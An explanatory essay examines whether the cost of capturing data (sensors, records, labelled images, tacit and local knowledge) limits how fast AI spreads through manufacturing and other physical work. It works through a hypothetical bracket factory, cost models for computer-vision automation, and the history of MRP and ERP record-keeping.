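# Data capture costs as a limit on the pace of AI deployment in the physical economy

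## What data capture is and how it could set the pace of automation

Data capture means turning the state of a workplace, or what its workers know and do, into digital records that a machine can use. Examples include scanning barcodes at a loading dock, logging an oven's temperature with a sensor, and filming an electrician wiring a panel. Office work mostly happens on computers and leaves records as a by-product. Work in the physical economy, meaning the sectors whose output depends on moving, making, growing, building or repairing things, often leaves no records, so someone has to pay separately to create them. People who forecast the effects of AI disagree about how much that expense will slow AI's spread.

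A hypothetical factory with ordinary record-keeping stamps and drills steel brackets. The foreman hands out work orders on paper. Inspectors measure a few brackets from each batch and fill in a form by hand, and a clerk scans the forms into a folder on Fridays. Each of the six presses stores its pressure and temperature readings in its own memory and timestamps them with its own clock. In March the share of rejected brackets doubles, and the manager asks an AI system why.

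The system can read the forms in the scanned folder, including the handwriting, and confirm that most of the rejects failed on the position of one hole. It cannot determine which press made them, because the press number appears only on the work orders, which are in a filing cabinet. Someone could copy the logs off all six presses, but would have to discover that the clock on Press 4 runs an hour slow before they could match them correctly to other records. Getting access to scattered records, cleaning them and joining them is called data integration. Even perfect integration might miss the cause. Suppose a new supplier's sheets arrive slightly bowed, and the one operator who noticed has been flattening them by hand but was on leave in March. No record mentions the bowed steel. Instrumentation (fitting sensors, cameras, tags or logging software to places, machines, goods or people) could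 have detected it, but only if someone had guessed beforehand that flatness was worth measuring.

In *The Real Bottleneck In Scaling Operations Is Capture*, Abubakar describes gaps like these from interviews with operators at 30 organisations in eight industries. Workers took equipment before anyone could record the checkout, and nobody could confirm that devices due for calibration had come back. Some numbers were in the system only because a worker had to enter something to close a task. An AI agent cannot tell these numbers from measurements unless the system stores evidence of the difference. Abubakar is a product manager at a software vendor, EZO, and recommends software as the remedy, so the interviews are better evidence that such gaps exist than of how much they matter.

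### What the data are for

An AI system can use captured data to train, to decide how to act, and to check afterwards whether it acted well. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI*, illustrate these uses with a home burglar alarm. More than 97% of home alarms are false, so a security company would like a machine that predicts which ones are real. The company builds the machine with training data, which record the sensor readings, the time of day and whether there was an intruder for each past alarm. The machine then makes predictions from input data, which are the current motion and camera readings from a house. The company improves the machine with feedback data, which match its predictions in real homes to what the guard found. A company without training data can still start, Agrawal and colleagues note, but may have to put up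 with a mediocre machine while feedback accumulates.

The legal definitions in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, make similar distinctions. They separate training data, which are used to fit a model's "learnable parameters", from input data, which the system uses to produce an output. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. Post-market monitoring covers the provider's collection of experience from actual use after that.

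The distinction matters for the bracket factory because each kind of data has different costs. Training data can come from elsewhere. A press manufacturer could pool logs from hundreds of customers and spread the cost among them, and a general-purpose model comes with most of its training done. Input data have to be captured continuously at the factory itself. Data for checking may be the most awkward to collect, since the result of a decision can appear weeks later in another building, when a customer returns the brackets. So even if training data became much cheaper, a factory could remain almost as hard to automate as before.

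### Knowledge that resists recording

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and gave riding a bicycle as an example. Cyclists make many small muscular movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and can no longer ride if they shift their full attention to those movements. Motion studies identify some of the movements and help with training, but Polanyi calls such studies "always incomplete", because a learner who has practised every fragment must still find the knack of coordinating them. Recognising things also depends on tacit knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised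 the man only from a film of him walking.

The Fuchs story also shows that a recording can capture what a person cannot explain. Fuchs could not have said what gave the man away, yet the film contained it, although the photographs did not. Similarly, a camera over the press could record how the operator flattens a sheet, whether or not the operator can explain it. Whether a machine could then learn the skill from the recording is a separate problem. Much of what is called tacit knowledge may also be easier to explain than how to ride a bicycle. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* takes up a distinction between know-how that nobody can put into words and know-how that people can articulate with some difficulty, and treats writing down the second kind as a matter of costs and benefits. The trick with the bowed steel is surely of the second kind, since the operator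 could have explained it in a minute if anyone had asked.

Other knowledge, which can be called local knowledge, is easy to put into words but hard to keep current. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called it "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". The paper's examples include knowing about a half-idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and the empty space on tramp steamers from which a shipper makes a living. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and so lose the differences that a particular decision depends on. The planner, in Hayek's view, must therefore leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". Hayek added that economic problems arise only because circumstances change.

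Hayek's point about statistics is weaker now that a database can hold a row for every pallet and a computer can search all the rows. Coyle (2022) is more cautious in *Socializing Data*, and compares current hopes for data-driven government to the 1930s dispute over whether socialist planners could calculate at all. Coyle argues that people construct the categories used to record data, and that reality keeps changing in ways those categories don't capture. A form with no box for flatness is a small example. Hayek's point about change holds up better. Yesterday's pallet positions are of little use this morning, so a firm has to keep paying for local knowledge.

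Both sorts of knowledge raise the cost of moving information from the people who have it to the place where a person or machine needs it. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure required to transfer it to a given place in a form that a given seeker can use. The paper's best figures come from an older study by David Teece of 26 international technology transfers. Transmitting and absorbing the know-how, beyond what was in the blueprints and equipment, accounted for between 2% and 59% of total project cost, and 19% on average. These transfers were between cooperating people, so they show only that the cost can be large and varies widely.

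Von Hippel also reports a study of 27 breakdowns in machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers shuttled between the plant and their laboratory, a two- or three-hour drive, about twice per problem on average. Each fact was easy to carry back, but nobody knew which facts the laboratory needed until the diagnosis was under way. This uncertainty seems to deserve more attention than the volume of uncaptured data, because recording everything in advance is a costly way to get the few facts that turn out to matter. There is also some reason for optimism, because stickiness is defined relative to whoever is seeking the information. An AI system that can look through a camera and ask the operator a question may need far less prepared data than older software did.

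### Rate limiters

A rate limiter is the step in a process whose speed sets the speed of the whole: speed it up and everything goes faster, speed up the other steps and little changes. The term comes from chemistry, where IUPAC's *rate-controlling step*, an entry in the international chemistry union's compendium of terms, makes it exact. Each step *i* has a control factor,

$$\text{CF}_i=\frac{\partial \ln v}{\partial \ln k_i}$$

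where *v* is the rate of the whole reaction and *k<sub>i</sub>* is the rate constant of the step. Roughly, it gives the percentage by which the whole speeds up when one step gets 1% faster. A step controls the rate if its factor is much larger than any other.

The definition carries over to a project whose steps follow one another. If step *i* takes time *t<sub>i</sub>* and the project takes *T*, the control factor works out as *t<sub>i</sub>/T*, the step's share of the total time. Say the bracket factory needs one month to set up an AI scheduling system, nine months to capture the data for it and two months to change how people work. Capture has a control factor of 0.75. Doing it twice as fast cuts the project from 12 months to 7.5, while setting up the software twice as fast saves two weeks. But if capture became ten times faster, the project would take 3.9 months and changing the work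 would fill just over half of them. Rate limiters get replaced. (If the steps can run side by side, only the longest one counts.)

Even if data capture takes nine months at each factory, it need not slow the whole economy, because ten thousand factories can do it at the same time. It limits the overall pace of automation when factories compete for something scarce, such as people who can do the integration, or when most of them never start. Its effect on that pace therefore depends on what kind of cost it is.

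A firm can remove some of the delay in data capture almost at once by spending more. For example, paper work orders in a filing cabinet already exist, so ten clerks can scan them in about a tenth of the time that one would need.

Some data takes time to collect no matter how much anyone spends. If a press breaks down once every five years, observing ten breakdowns of that press takes about 50 years. A manufacturer with 500 such presses in the field can pool their data and see about a hundred breakdowns a year, but pooling doesn't show how a new model will behave when it is twenty years old. Von Hippel cites a jet engine whose maintenance cost had fallen to 30% of its initial level after ten years in service, because users had learned to maintain it better. He also cites hybrid corn, which breeders had to develop separately for each locality's soil, rainfall and pests. Each field trial takes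 a growing season.

Firms could pay for some data capture today but sensibly don't. A sensor on a press that runs two days a month, for example, may never earn back its price. Von Hippel reasons that the incentive to make information easier to transfer depends on how often somebody wants to transfer it, and the same logic applies here. These costs mostly change the order of automation. Firms automate busy, valuable sites first and leave the rest until sensors get cheaper or the data become worth more.

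Better AI would ease some limits on data capture more than others. It would read paper forms at almost no cost, and by making data more useful, it would make some unprofitable capture profitable. It would do much less to shorten the wait for events such as breakdowns to occur, though a model that could learn from three breakdowns instead of thirty would reduce that wait too.

### The claim and its rivals

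Abubakar writes, "The real bottleneck in scaling operations isn't automation. It's capture." In the terms above, this means that capture has the largest control factor in AI deployment across the physical economy, and that it depends enough on calendar time or scarce labour that spending more would not quickly change that. If the claim is right, it matters for takeoff speed, which is how quickly the world moves from AI of roughly human ability to far greater AI ability or economic growth. Slow automation alone does not establish the claim, because at least four other things would also slow automation.

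- Reliability. The system has the information it needs and still makes too many mistakes for the job. How many is too many depends on what a mistake costs, as with a missed burglar. Here the test is to supply complete and correct records and see whether the errors stop.
- Hardware. The robot's hands are too clumsy, or the machine costs too much. A person steering the robot by remote control brings human know-how to the job, so if the robot is still too slow with a skilled person at the controls, missing data cannot be the main reason.
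- Regulation. Rules forbid a use or make it slow to approve. They also move: the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, along with the EU's civil aviation and machinery regulations, to simplify how the AI rules apply. Comparing places that have the same technology and different rules would show the effect, with the complication that some rules themselves require firms to capture data.
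- Reorganisation of work. The records exist and the system is good, but nobody has changed the jobs, layouts and habits around it. Firms that already hold complete records should then adopt AI hardly faster than their neighbours.

Reorganisation is more closely tied to data capture than the others are, because it can remove the need for it. The economist David Autor named the difficulty of automating tacit skills "Polanyi's paradox". According to a summary published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, one way round it is to control the environment so that the task becomes easier for a machine. A factory that has its steel delivered flat, in fixed trays, no longer needs to record what the operator knew about bowed sheets. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, also gives a reason to doubt that more records would always help. Computers had by then done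 little for the productivity of cooks, cleaners and security guards, and Autor argued that this was because the core of such work relies very little on processing information. Software could plan a trucker's route, but the trucker still had to drive. Machines that see and move have since weakened that argument, but it is still a reason not to assume that more data would be enough to automate every remaining job.

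Comparisons between firms can also mislead because well-run firms tend both to keep good records and to be good at changing how they work. If a survey finds more automation where there are more data, good management could explain both. Evidence from firms that changed only their data capture, and kept the same managers and machines, would be much stronger.

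## How the cost of data enters the decision to automate a task

The inspectors at the bracket factory look for cracks as well as misplaced holes, and a camera with the right software could do some of this work. Whether the factory should buy such a system depends on how much inspection time it saves and how much it costs, including the cost of the pictures needed to train it. Many economists who study automation have started with the easier question of whether a machine could do a task at all. They call such tasks "exposed", though an exposed task may still be cheaper to leave to people.

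*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) works out when it pays to automate an exposed task. It applies its method to computer vision (software that interprets images), because researchers have measured fairly well how the accuracy of such software improves with more data and computing.

### Choosing how accurate the system should be

A firm in this framework does not simply automate a task or leave it alone. It picks an accuracy level, *a*, and people do whatever work remains at that level. Slightly rearranged, the firm's total cost is

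$$C(a)=W\,[1-\delta\,r(a)]+\kappa(a)$$

where *W* is what the firm pays people to do the whole task today and *δ* is the fraction of the work that depends on seeing. The share of that visual work which the system takes over is *r(a)*, and *κ(a)* is the cost of building and running the system. The firm finds the accuracy that makes *C* smallest and adopts the system if the result is below *W*.

To estimate *r(a)*, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the system removes. If a worker sorts returned parts into 16 equally likely bins, picking the right bin takes four yes-or-no decisions. If software narrows the choice to four bins, two decisions remain, so the software has done half of the visual work. The evidence for this rule comes largely from psychology experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more options. The rule may be a poor guide to inspection, because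 an inspector who has to look at every bracket anyway might save no time when software halves the uncertainty about each one.

The cost *κ(a)* climbs more and more steeply as accuracy improves. Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*, fitted a formula to published experiments and to industrial projects by IBM's clients. For a model that had already learned from other images, their formula implies

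$$\text{error}\propto D^{-0.123}$$

where *D* is the number of training images for the new task. Halving the error then takes about 280 times as much data. If 1,000 images gave 90% accuracy, 95% would take 280,000 images and 97.5% would take about 78 million. The last of these numbers deserves little trust. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, used the same formula and warned that it rests on no examples above 95% accuracy, although about 40% of vision tasks need more than that.

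The labour saved grows only in proportion to the uncertainty removed, so a firm keeps paying for accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than it saves. If the system matches human accuracy before that point, the firm automates the visual work completely. Otherwise it automates only part of it and keeps people for the hard cases. If the fixed cost of building any system exceeds the possible savings, the firm does not automate.

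### Pricing the data

Li and colleagues assume that a firm collects a training set at the start and then replaces it at regular intervals. The cost of the data over the life of the system is

$$K=pD+\sum_{t=1}^{L}\frac{n\,p\,D}{(1+d)^{t}}$$

- *p* is the cost of collecting and labelling one image.
- *D* is the number of images in the training set.
- *n* is the number of times a year that the firm replaces the set.
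- *L* is the number of years the system stays in use, and *t* counts those years.
- *d* is the discount rate, which makes later spending count for less because the money can earn a return in the meantime.

Data must be renewed because products and conditions change. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) gives the example of a semiconductor plant, where engineers must retrain a conventional inspection system for every new circuit board design or type of defect.

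Li and colleagues calculate the price *p* of a labelled image from wages. They divide a worker's yearly pay for the visual work by the number of judgements the worker makes in a year, then multiply by eight because they assume that eight people label each image to make the labels reliable. Suppose an inspector earns $50,000, spends 10% of the job looking for cracks, and makes 80,000 judgements a year about them. Each judgement costs 6.25 cents, so an image with eight labels costs 50 cents.

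A training set of 50,000 pictures at that price costs $25,000. Replacing it once a year for five years, at a discount rate of 5%, adds about $108,000, for a total of about $133,000. The inspector's time on the task is worth $5,000 a year, or about $21,600 over the same five years at the same discount rate. So the factory would need seven such inspectors to cover the cost of the data alone, even if the system took over all of their work on cracks.

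Li and colleagues use harsher assumptions than this example. They assume that firms replace the data six times a year and pay for a team of engineers, which costs $2.14 million at the start and about $295,000 a year afterwards. What follows applies these assumptions to the same crack-detection task.

| What the savings have to cover | Cost over five years | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data, replaced once a year | $133,000 | 7 |
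| Data, replaced six times a year | $674,000 | 32 |
| Engineering alone | $3.42 million | 159 |
| Engineering, and data replaced six times a year | $4.10 million | 190 |

Data make up only 16% of the cost in the last row. That share depends heavily on the engineering figure, which Li and colleagues took from a single IBM project and adjusted for wage growth. That project forecast a time series and did not involve images. The assumption that a factory replaces its whole training set every two months looks pessimistic if the factory makes the same bracket all year, since most of the old pictures would still be usable.

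Collecting pictures takes time as well as money. A single inspection station handling 80,000 brackets a year would need seven and a half months to produce the first 50,000 pictures, and it could not produce the 300,000 a year that six renewals require. Seven stations would produce the first set in about a month.

### Spreading the cost over many sites

The seven inspectors do not have to work in the same factory. If *N* sites share a system, the cost to each is

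$$\frac{K}{N}+k$$

where *K* is now everything the sites can share and *k* is whatever each site has to pay for itself. Twenty factories sharing the $133,000 of data would pay about $6,700 each, which a factory with a single inspector could recover if *k* were small. But if *k* were $30,000, that factory would lose money however many others joined. Sharing can reduce the first term almost to nothing and does not touch the second.

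To estimate how many tasks are worth automating in the United States, Li and colleagues studied 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using O\*NET, the Department of Labor's catalogue of what each job involves. In 2023, they surveyed 3,778 people online about how often workers make mistakes on these tasks. They call the respondents domain experts, though people qualified mainly by saying they knew the occupation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements and categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers checked its answers. Li and colleagues then combined these estimates with official figures on wages and firm sizes.

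If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be cost-effective for work that earns only 10.8% of the wages and benefits in exposed visual work. Full automation accounts for 2.4 percentage points of this and partial automation for 8.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If all the firms in an industry group could share one system for each task, the figure would rise to 96.7%, and sharing across the whole economy would raise it to 99.6%. Even then, the savings would be less than 4% of all US pay, because most work is not exposed visual work.

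The type of task also affects how much work computer vision could take over. Li and colleagues find that systems shared across an industry group could take over about 24% of airport security screeners' work time, which is nearly all of their visual work. For zoologists, the figure is about 6%, less than half of their visual work, because identifying animals means choosing among more than 250 categories.

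These results update a line of work that Svanberg and colleagues began with a simpler model, in which a firm either matched human accuracy or did not automate. In their example, checking ingredients takes up about 6% of a baker's job, so a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year by automating the checks, far less than a vision system would cost. They called the size at which a system breaks even its minimum viable scale. They estimated that automation was worth its cost for tasks making up 23% of the wages paid for visual work if firms acted alone, and 88% if one system served the whole country. The lower firm-level figure in 2026 does not mean that automation had become less attractive, because the two studies make different assumptions. For example, Svanberg and colleagues assumed that systems are retrained once a year, while Li and colleagues assume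 six times.

Some of the same researchers gave the argument its popular name in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. They argued that a general model can do most of what a business needs, but that adapting it to the particular business is a costly "last mile", and only large users can spread that cost widely enough. They expected vendors to solve much of the problem by selling the same system to many firms.

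Li and colleagues regard sharing within industries as a realistic near-term path. That seems optimistic, because their calculation treats an entire industry group as one firm and leaves out the cost of connecting each site. Svanberg and colleagues were more doubtful, because firms may refuse to share sensitive images and vendors have to win over each customer separately. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside vendor would have had pictures of those parts. In their simulations, shared systems that grew by 20% a year led to a lot of automation within a decade, while growth of 5% a year took several decades to have its full effect.

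### Whether general models need fewer examples

All of these estimates assume that firms fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on pictures of their own task. A general model that could spot a crack after seeing two or three examples would reduce *D* to almost nothing. With 500 pictures instead of 50,000, the data in the earlier example would cost about $1,300 over five years, and the savings on one inspector's time would easily cover it.

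Li and colleagues' own experiments give some support to this. They fine-tuned an image model in 80 configurations, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories. In a task with two categories and 25,000 images, they calculate that the system would take over 80.4% of the visual work, and that 1% more data would increase this share by only 0.01%. Doubling the data would raise it to about 81%. A firm facing returns like these would sensibly buy far fewer pictures. The calculation goes well beyond the experiments, though, because the largest training set they tried for two categories had 2,600 images. They also used everyday photographs both for the original training and for the new tasks, which may make the transfer easier than it would be for cracked steel. (Thompson and colleagues did look for an effect of the difference between old and new images, and found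 none that was statistically significant.)

Vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, offer more direct evidence. *InspectorGPT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to compare each item with a picture of a defect-free one, as human inspectors do, and it performed well on test collections it had not seen in training. If that carries over to real factories, inspecting a new type of bracket might require a single photograph of a sound one instead of thousands of photographs of defective ones. *GenAU* (Zhou, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) also tested its model on collections it had not trained on. On two collections of industrial images, the model detected defective items better than comparable methods that needed no examples of the new items. It was worse than specialised methods at marking exactly where the defects were.

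Locating defects precisely is a common weak point. The review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes vision-language models as promising for new products or defects that have no training set yet, but describes locating fine defects as an unsolved problem. One reason, according to *ZSG-IAD* (2026), is that industrial defects tend to be subtle scratches, contamination or microcracks, which general models struggle to describe precisely.

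Other weaknesses come from missing local knowledge. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) describes general models that write fluent inspection reports but give the wrong maintenance codes or refer to procedures that do not exist. These models have also had no exposure to the list of defects that matter at a particular site. Many of them shrink each picture before analysing it, which can erase small defects. Higher resolution would fix this last problem, but the factory would still have to supply its codes and list of defects.

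Even if the factory needs fewer examples to train the system, it still needs data to test it. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 1% of cracked brackets, the factory has to test it on about 300 cracked brackets, even if the system catches them all. If one bracket in 500 is cracked, finding that many means inspecting about 150,000 brackets, which is nearly two years of work for the inspector in the example. Cracking some brackets on purpose would be quicker, if the artificial cracks look like the real ones.

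Svanberg and colleagues tested a scenario with free data, free computing and a small engineering team that cost $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards. The share of pay for visual tasks that was worth automating at firm level rose from 23% to 49%. About half of this work was still cheaper to leave to people, because each firm had too little of it to justify a system costing roughly $700,000 over five years. In a separate test, halving the price of data alone raised the share to no more than 33%.

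### Sensors, integration and upkeep

The formula for *K* leaves out input data, which here means a camera running at every inspection station. Li and colleagues' price per image covers only the time of the people who make the judgements. Svanberg and colleagues came closer to the full cost of capture. They asked survey respondents whether anyone already recorded images of the task and its outcomes, and how expensive it would be to start. A camera above a conveyor belt counted as very cheap and special equipment as very expensive. They converted the answers into prices of between $0 and $21 per image, using a scale they made up. The wide range is more informative than the exact dollar values. A hospital that stores X-rays with their diagnoses already has both the images and the labels for its training data, whereas nobody photographs a worker checking that cargo is properly loaded.

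Integration also raises *k*. The camera has to trigger something that removes bad brackets from the line, and its results have to reach the records the manager uses. Li and colleagues include deployment in their engineering figure, but they count it once per system, however many sites the system serves. That makes sense for software that works the same way everywhere, but it understates the cost for factories with different conveyors, lighting and databases.

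A firm that rents a general model and pays per use might avoid most of the engineering, and its decision would then depend on running costs. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI when computing, including retries, plus human review and correction costs no more than having a person do the task. The remaining savings have to cover any fixed investment in integration. If checking the system's results took 30% of the time that inspection takes now, the maximum saving per inspector over five years would fall from $21,600 to about $15,200, before computing costs.

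Engineering is likely to get cheaper as AI takes over more programming, which would make data a larger share of the total cost. If the engineering in the table cost 95% less, the share for data replaced six times a year would rise from 16% to about 80%. Brookings made the general point that when the cost of computing falls faster than the cost of data or staff, data or staff becomes the bottleneck. Whether data becomes the bottleneck here depends on whether *D* also shrinks, and the inspection models of 2026 suggest that it will for many tasks.

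Yearly upkeep alone can rule out automation at a small site. Suppose a factory has one inspector, whose work checking for cracks is worth $5,000 a year. If cleaning the camera, adjusting it for new products and checking its results cost $6,000 a year, the factory should turn the system down even if a vendor offered it for free. At a plant with 20 such inspectors, the same work would be worth $100,000 a year, which would easily cover the same upkeep.

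## Company records: the long work of installing MRP and ERP

Suppose one of the bracket factory's customers makes hospital trolleys. Before it can promise 100 trolleys for the tenth week of the year, it has to work out how many brackets, wheels and screws to buy, and when. Manufacturers have used software called material requirements planning (MRP) for this since the 1970s. The software needs accurate records of what is on the shelves, so these firms have decades of experience with the cost of capturing data.

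### How MRP turns records into orders

MRP starts from a production schedule. According to *World Class Master Scheduling*, a book on production planning, the software then looks up each product's parts list, which gives the quantity of each component and its lead time (how long it takes to make or arrive). It then checks the stock records. A thesis by de Estaba (1980) divides the rest of the calculation into netting, offsetting for lead time, and explosion.

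Netting subtracts what the firm already has from what it needs:

$$N=\max(0,\;G-H-R)$$

Here *G* is the number of parts needed, *H* is the number in stock, *R* is the number already on order that will arrive in time, and *N* is the number still to order. Each trolley takes four brackets, so *G* is 400. If the firm has 150 brackets on record and another 50 on the way, it has to order 200 more. The supplier takes three weeks, so offsetting puts the order in week 7. Explosion repeats the calculation for whatever goes into each part. If the firm made its own brackets, it would need steel for 200 of them in week 7, and the software would check that against the steel in stock.

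This simple calculation gives the right order only if *H* is correct. Suppose only 90 brackets are on the shelf, because somebody took 60 for a repair job and didn't write it down. The software still orders 200. The firm ends up with 340 brackets, enough for 85 trolleys, and the other 15 stay unfinished while their wheels and screws sit in the stockroom. An outdated parts list can cause a similar shortage. If engineers have changed the design to five brackets per trolley and nobody has updated the list, the firm will be 100 brackets short even if its stock records are correct.

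Mistakes did less harm under older methods. A storekeeper reordered brackets whenever the pile fell below a certain level, and kept the pile large enough to cover most mistakes. MRP saves money partly by shrinking the pile, so the firm depends more on accurate records.

### How accurate the records have to be

If each record is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the probability that all the records for a product with *n* parts are right is *p<sup>n</sup>*. For a trolley with 20 different parts and records that are 95% accurate, that probability is 36%.

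| Different parts in the product | Each record 95% likely to be right | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

These figures overstate the problem. A record that is too low leads the firm to buy too many parts, which wastes money but delays nothing. If half the errors are of this kind, a 20-part trolley with 95% accurate records has a 60% chance of having no shortage. If spare stock covers four out of five of the remaining errors, the chance rises to 90%. Errors also tend to cluster, for example on one careless shift, so more products have none.

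The American Production and Inventory Control Society promoted a rule of thumb that 95% of stock records must be correct for a firm to benefit from MRP. Brown tested this rule with a simulation in *Inventory inaccuracy in material requirements planning implementation*. Brown varied the frequency and size of record errors and where in the production process they occurred, and measured the cost of carrying excess stock and the share of units that finished late. The frequency of errors had a large effect and their size had very little. One likely reason is that a trolley can't be finished whether it is missing one bracket or four.

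Brown concluded that the 95% standard was "basically valid", but that components near the end of production deserved extra care because they are worth more and take longer to replace. Spare stock reduced the harm from errors. However, errors could also stop extra stock from reducing late deliveries as it normally would, presumably because the extra stock was often of the wrong parts.

A writer for TechTarget, a technology publisher, says a firm can use MRP without meeting a strict accuracy target, but that worse records will lead to more shortages, more stock, or both. This view seems more useful than a fixed threshold because it lets a firm compare the cost of errors with the cost of preventing them.

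### What it takes to keep them accurate

Preventing errors mostly meant changing how people handled parts. Factories put their stock in a locked room, with a clerk to record everything that went in or out. (Shops can't do this, because customers have to be able to reach the goods.) Factories also replaced the annual count of all their stock with cycle counting, in which someone counts a few kinds of part every day and looks for the cause of any error.

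This work is ongoing. A factory that stocks 5,000 kinds of part and counts each four times a year makes 20,000 counts. At five minutes each, they take about 1,670 hours a year, which is close to a full-time job in addition to the stockroom clerk's.

Installing better software does little to reduce the work. Panorama Consulting's *Why MRP Software Isn't Fixing Your Data Accuracy Problems* attributes bad records to late entries, parts lists that miss engineering changes, and data that nobody is responsible for correcting. If a manufacturer buys a modern system but still counts its stock once a year, the consultancy expects the records to lose accuracy within a quarter.

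Some firms that did the work reported large gains. Philadelphia Mixers, a machinery maker, reported that its stock records became 98% accurate and its on-time deliveries rose from 25% to more than 95%. Wheeled Coach, which builds ambulances, cut its inventory by more than 30% in two years with a system it updated daily. Firms with disappointing results had less reason to publicise them, so these cases are a poor guide to the average gain.

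An AI planner would face the same problem with the missing 60 brackets, but it could help by deciding what to count first. If the firm had shipped trolleys without recording any brackets as used, for example, the planner could send someone to check the bracket shelf. Fewer counts might be enough, but someone or something would still have to look at the shelf.

### What ERP cost

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software extended shared records beyond parts to the whole firm. When a salesperson enters an order, the system can update the production plan, stock records and invoices together. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) cites a typical total cost of about $15 million. Installation took one to three years, averaging 21 months, and firms waited an average of 31 months for the benefits to begin. These figures come mostly from large companies, and smaller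 firms paid much less.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* cites a survey in which the typical start-up cost was $20.5 million. The two studies break the cost down differently, but hardware and software make up less than half of it in both.

| | Hitt and colleagues | Brynjolfsson and Hitt |
|---|---|---|
| Typical total | $15 million | $20.5 million |
| Hardware | 14% | Under 4% |
| Software | 16% | 16% |
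| Everything else | 70% | About 80% |

For Hitt and colleagues, "everything else" consists of consulting (60%), plus training and other internal staff costs (10%). Computerworld published Brynjolfsson's figures for the larger project in more detail. Implementation, which includes pilots, consulting and redesigning work processes, cost $9.3 million. Deployment, which includes labour, travel and training, cost $7.5 million.

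Not all of this is the cost of data capture. Neither breakdown has a separate line for data conversion, which means cleaning old records and moving them into the new system. The National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), a report on a workshop, includes an estimate that 90% to 95% of the cost of a major re-engineering project goes on "training, testing, data conversion" and other things besides hardware and software, but it doesn't give data conversion's share.

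If we guess that a quarter of the implementation money in the $20.5 million project went on data conversion, the conversion cost about $2.3 million, or 11% of the total. The true cost could easily be higher, because the survey left out the time of existing employees, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt note. These employees are often the only people who know, for example, that two part numbers refer to the same bracket, so they probably did much of the data cleaning.

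The economist Tim Bresnahan argued at the workshop that the usual bottleneck was inventing new ways of doing business, not the technology. Firms had to work out what customers wanted and how to change people's jobs, which is harder to learn systematically than engineering. Bresnahan also pointed out that business systems have to fit each company's peculiarities. Most of the cost therefore recurs at every firm.

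Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, where old habits limited the benefit of new equipment. The company bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products, but its workers still avoided stopping a machine to change products, as they had learned to do before, and large stocks of half-finished goods built up. Better records would not have solved this problem. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a handpicked group of young employees, and productivity rose so much that it had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

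Brynjolfsson and Hitt also describe a narrower project in which the cost of capture is easier to see. Sales representatives at Baxter, a medical supplier, used to write out hospitals' purchase orders by hand, at an estimated $25 to $35 each. A large hospital could generate 50,000 orders a year, so its paperwork might cost $1.25 million to $1.75 million. Baxter spent $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically, plus about $3 million a year to run it, and saved $10 million to $15 million a year. If those savings are before running costs, the system paid for itself in roughly two and a half to four years.

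Baxter also gained data on how much stock each hospital held, and used it to take over much of the work of running the hospitals' stockrooms. Hospitals had to place orders anyway, so ordering electronically created a useful record with little extra effort. Counting brackets on a shelf, by contrast, is an additional task.

### What firms got for the money

Hitt and colleagues measured the returns on ERP using records of licences sold between 1986 and 1998 by the American arm of the German company SAP, the largest ERP vendor. The records gave the date of each purchase and the date the system went live. The researchers matched about 350 buyers to their published accounts, compared them with other listed companies, and then compared the buyers' results before, during and after installation.

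Companies that bought ERP were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than other companies. In a smaller sample, after adjusting for each company's investment in computers, the difference was 1.7% to 2.7%. These differences could simply mean that well-run companies were more likely to buy ERP, so the comparison over time is more informative.

Productivity was 3.6% higher during installation than before, although Hitt and colleagues had expected it to fall during installation and stay low for a while afterwards. It fell by 4.7% on completion, leaving it about 1.1% below where it had started. None of these changes was statistically significant, but in the smaller sample the fall on completion was 6.9% and was significant. The early gains may have come from parts of the system that were already running before the project officially ended, or from firms tightening their stock policies or cutting the number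 of suppliers at the same time.

The data end too early to show whether productivity later recovered, as it would in a J-curve, where measured productivity falls after adoption and then rises. Investors seem to have expected a benefit, since the buyers' market value was 7.9% higher after installation than before.

Stock management improved more clearly. For a given amount of inventory, the buyers sold about 18% more goods during installation than before it, and about 34% more afterwards. This is consistent with better records letting firms hold less spare stock. But the analysis controlled only for industry and year, so some of the increase could come from lasting differences between early and late buyers.

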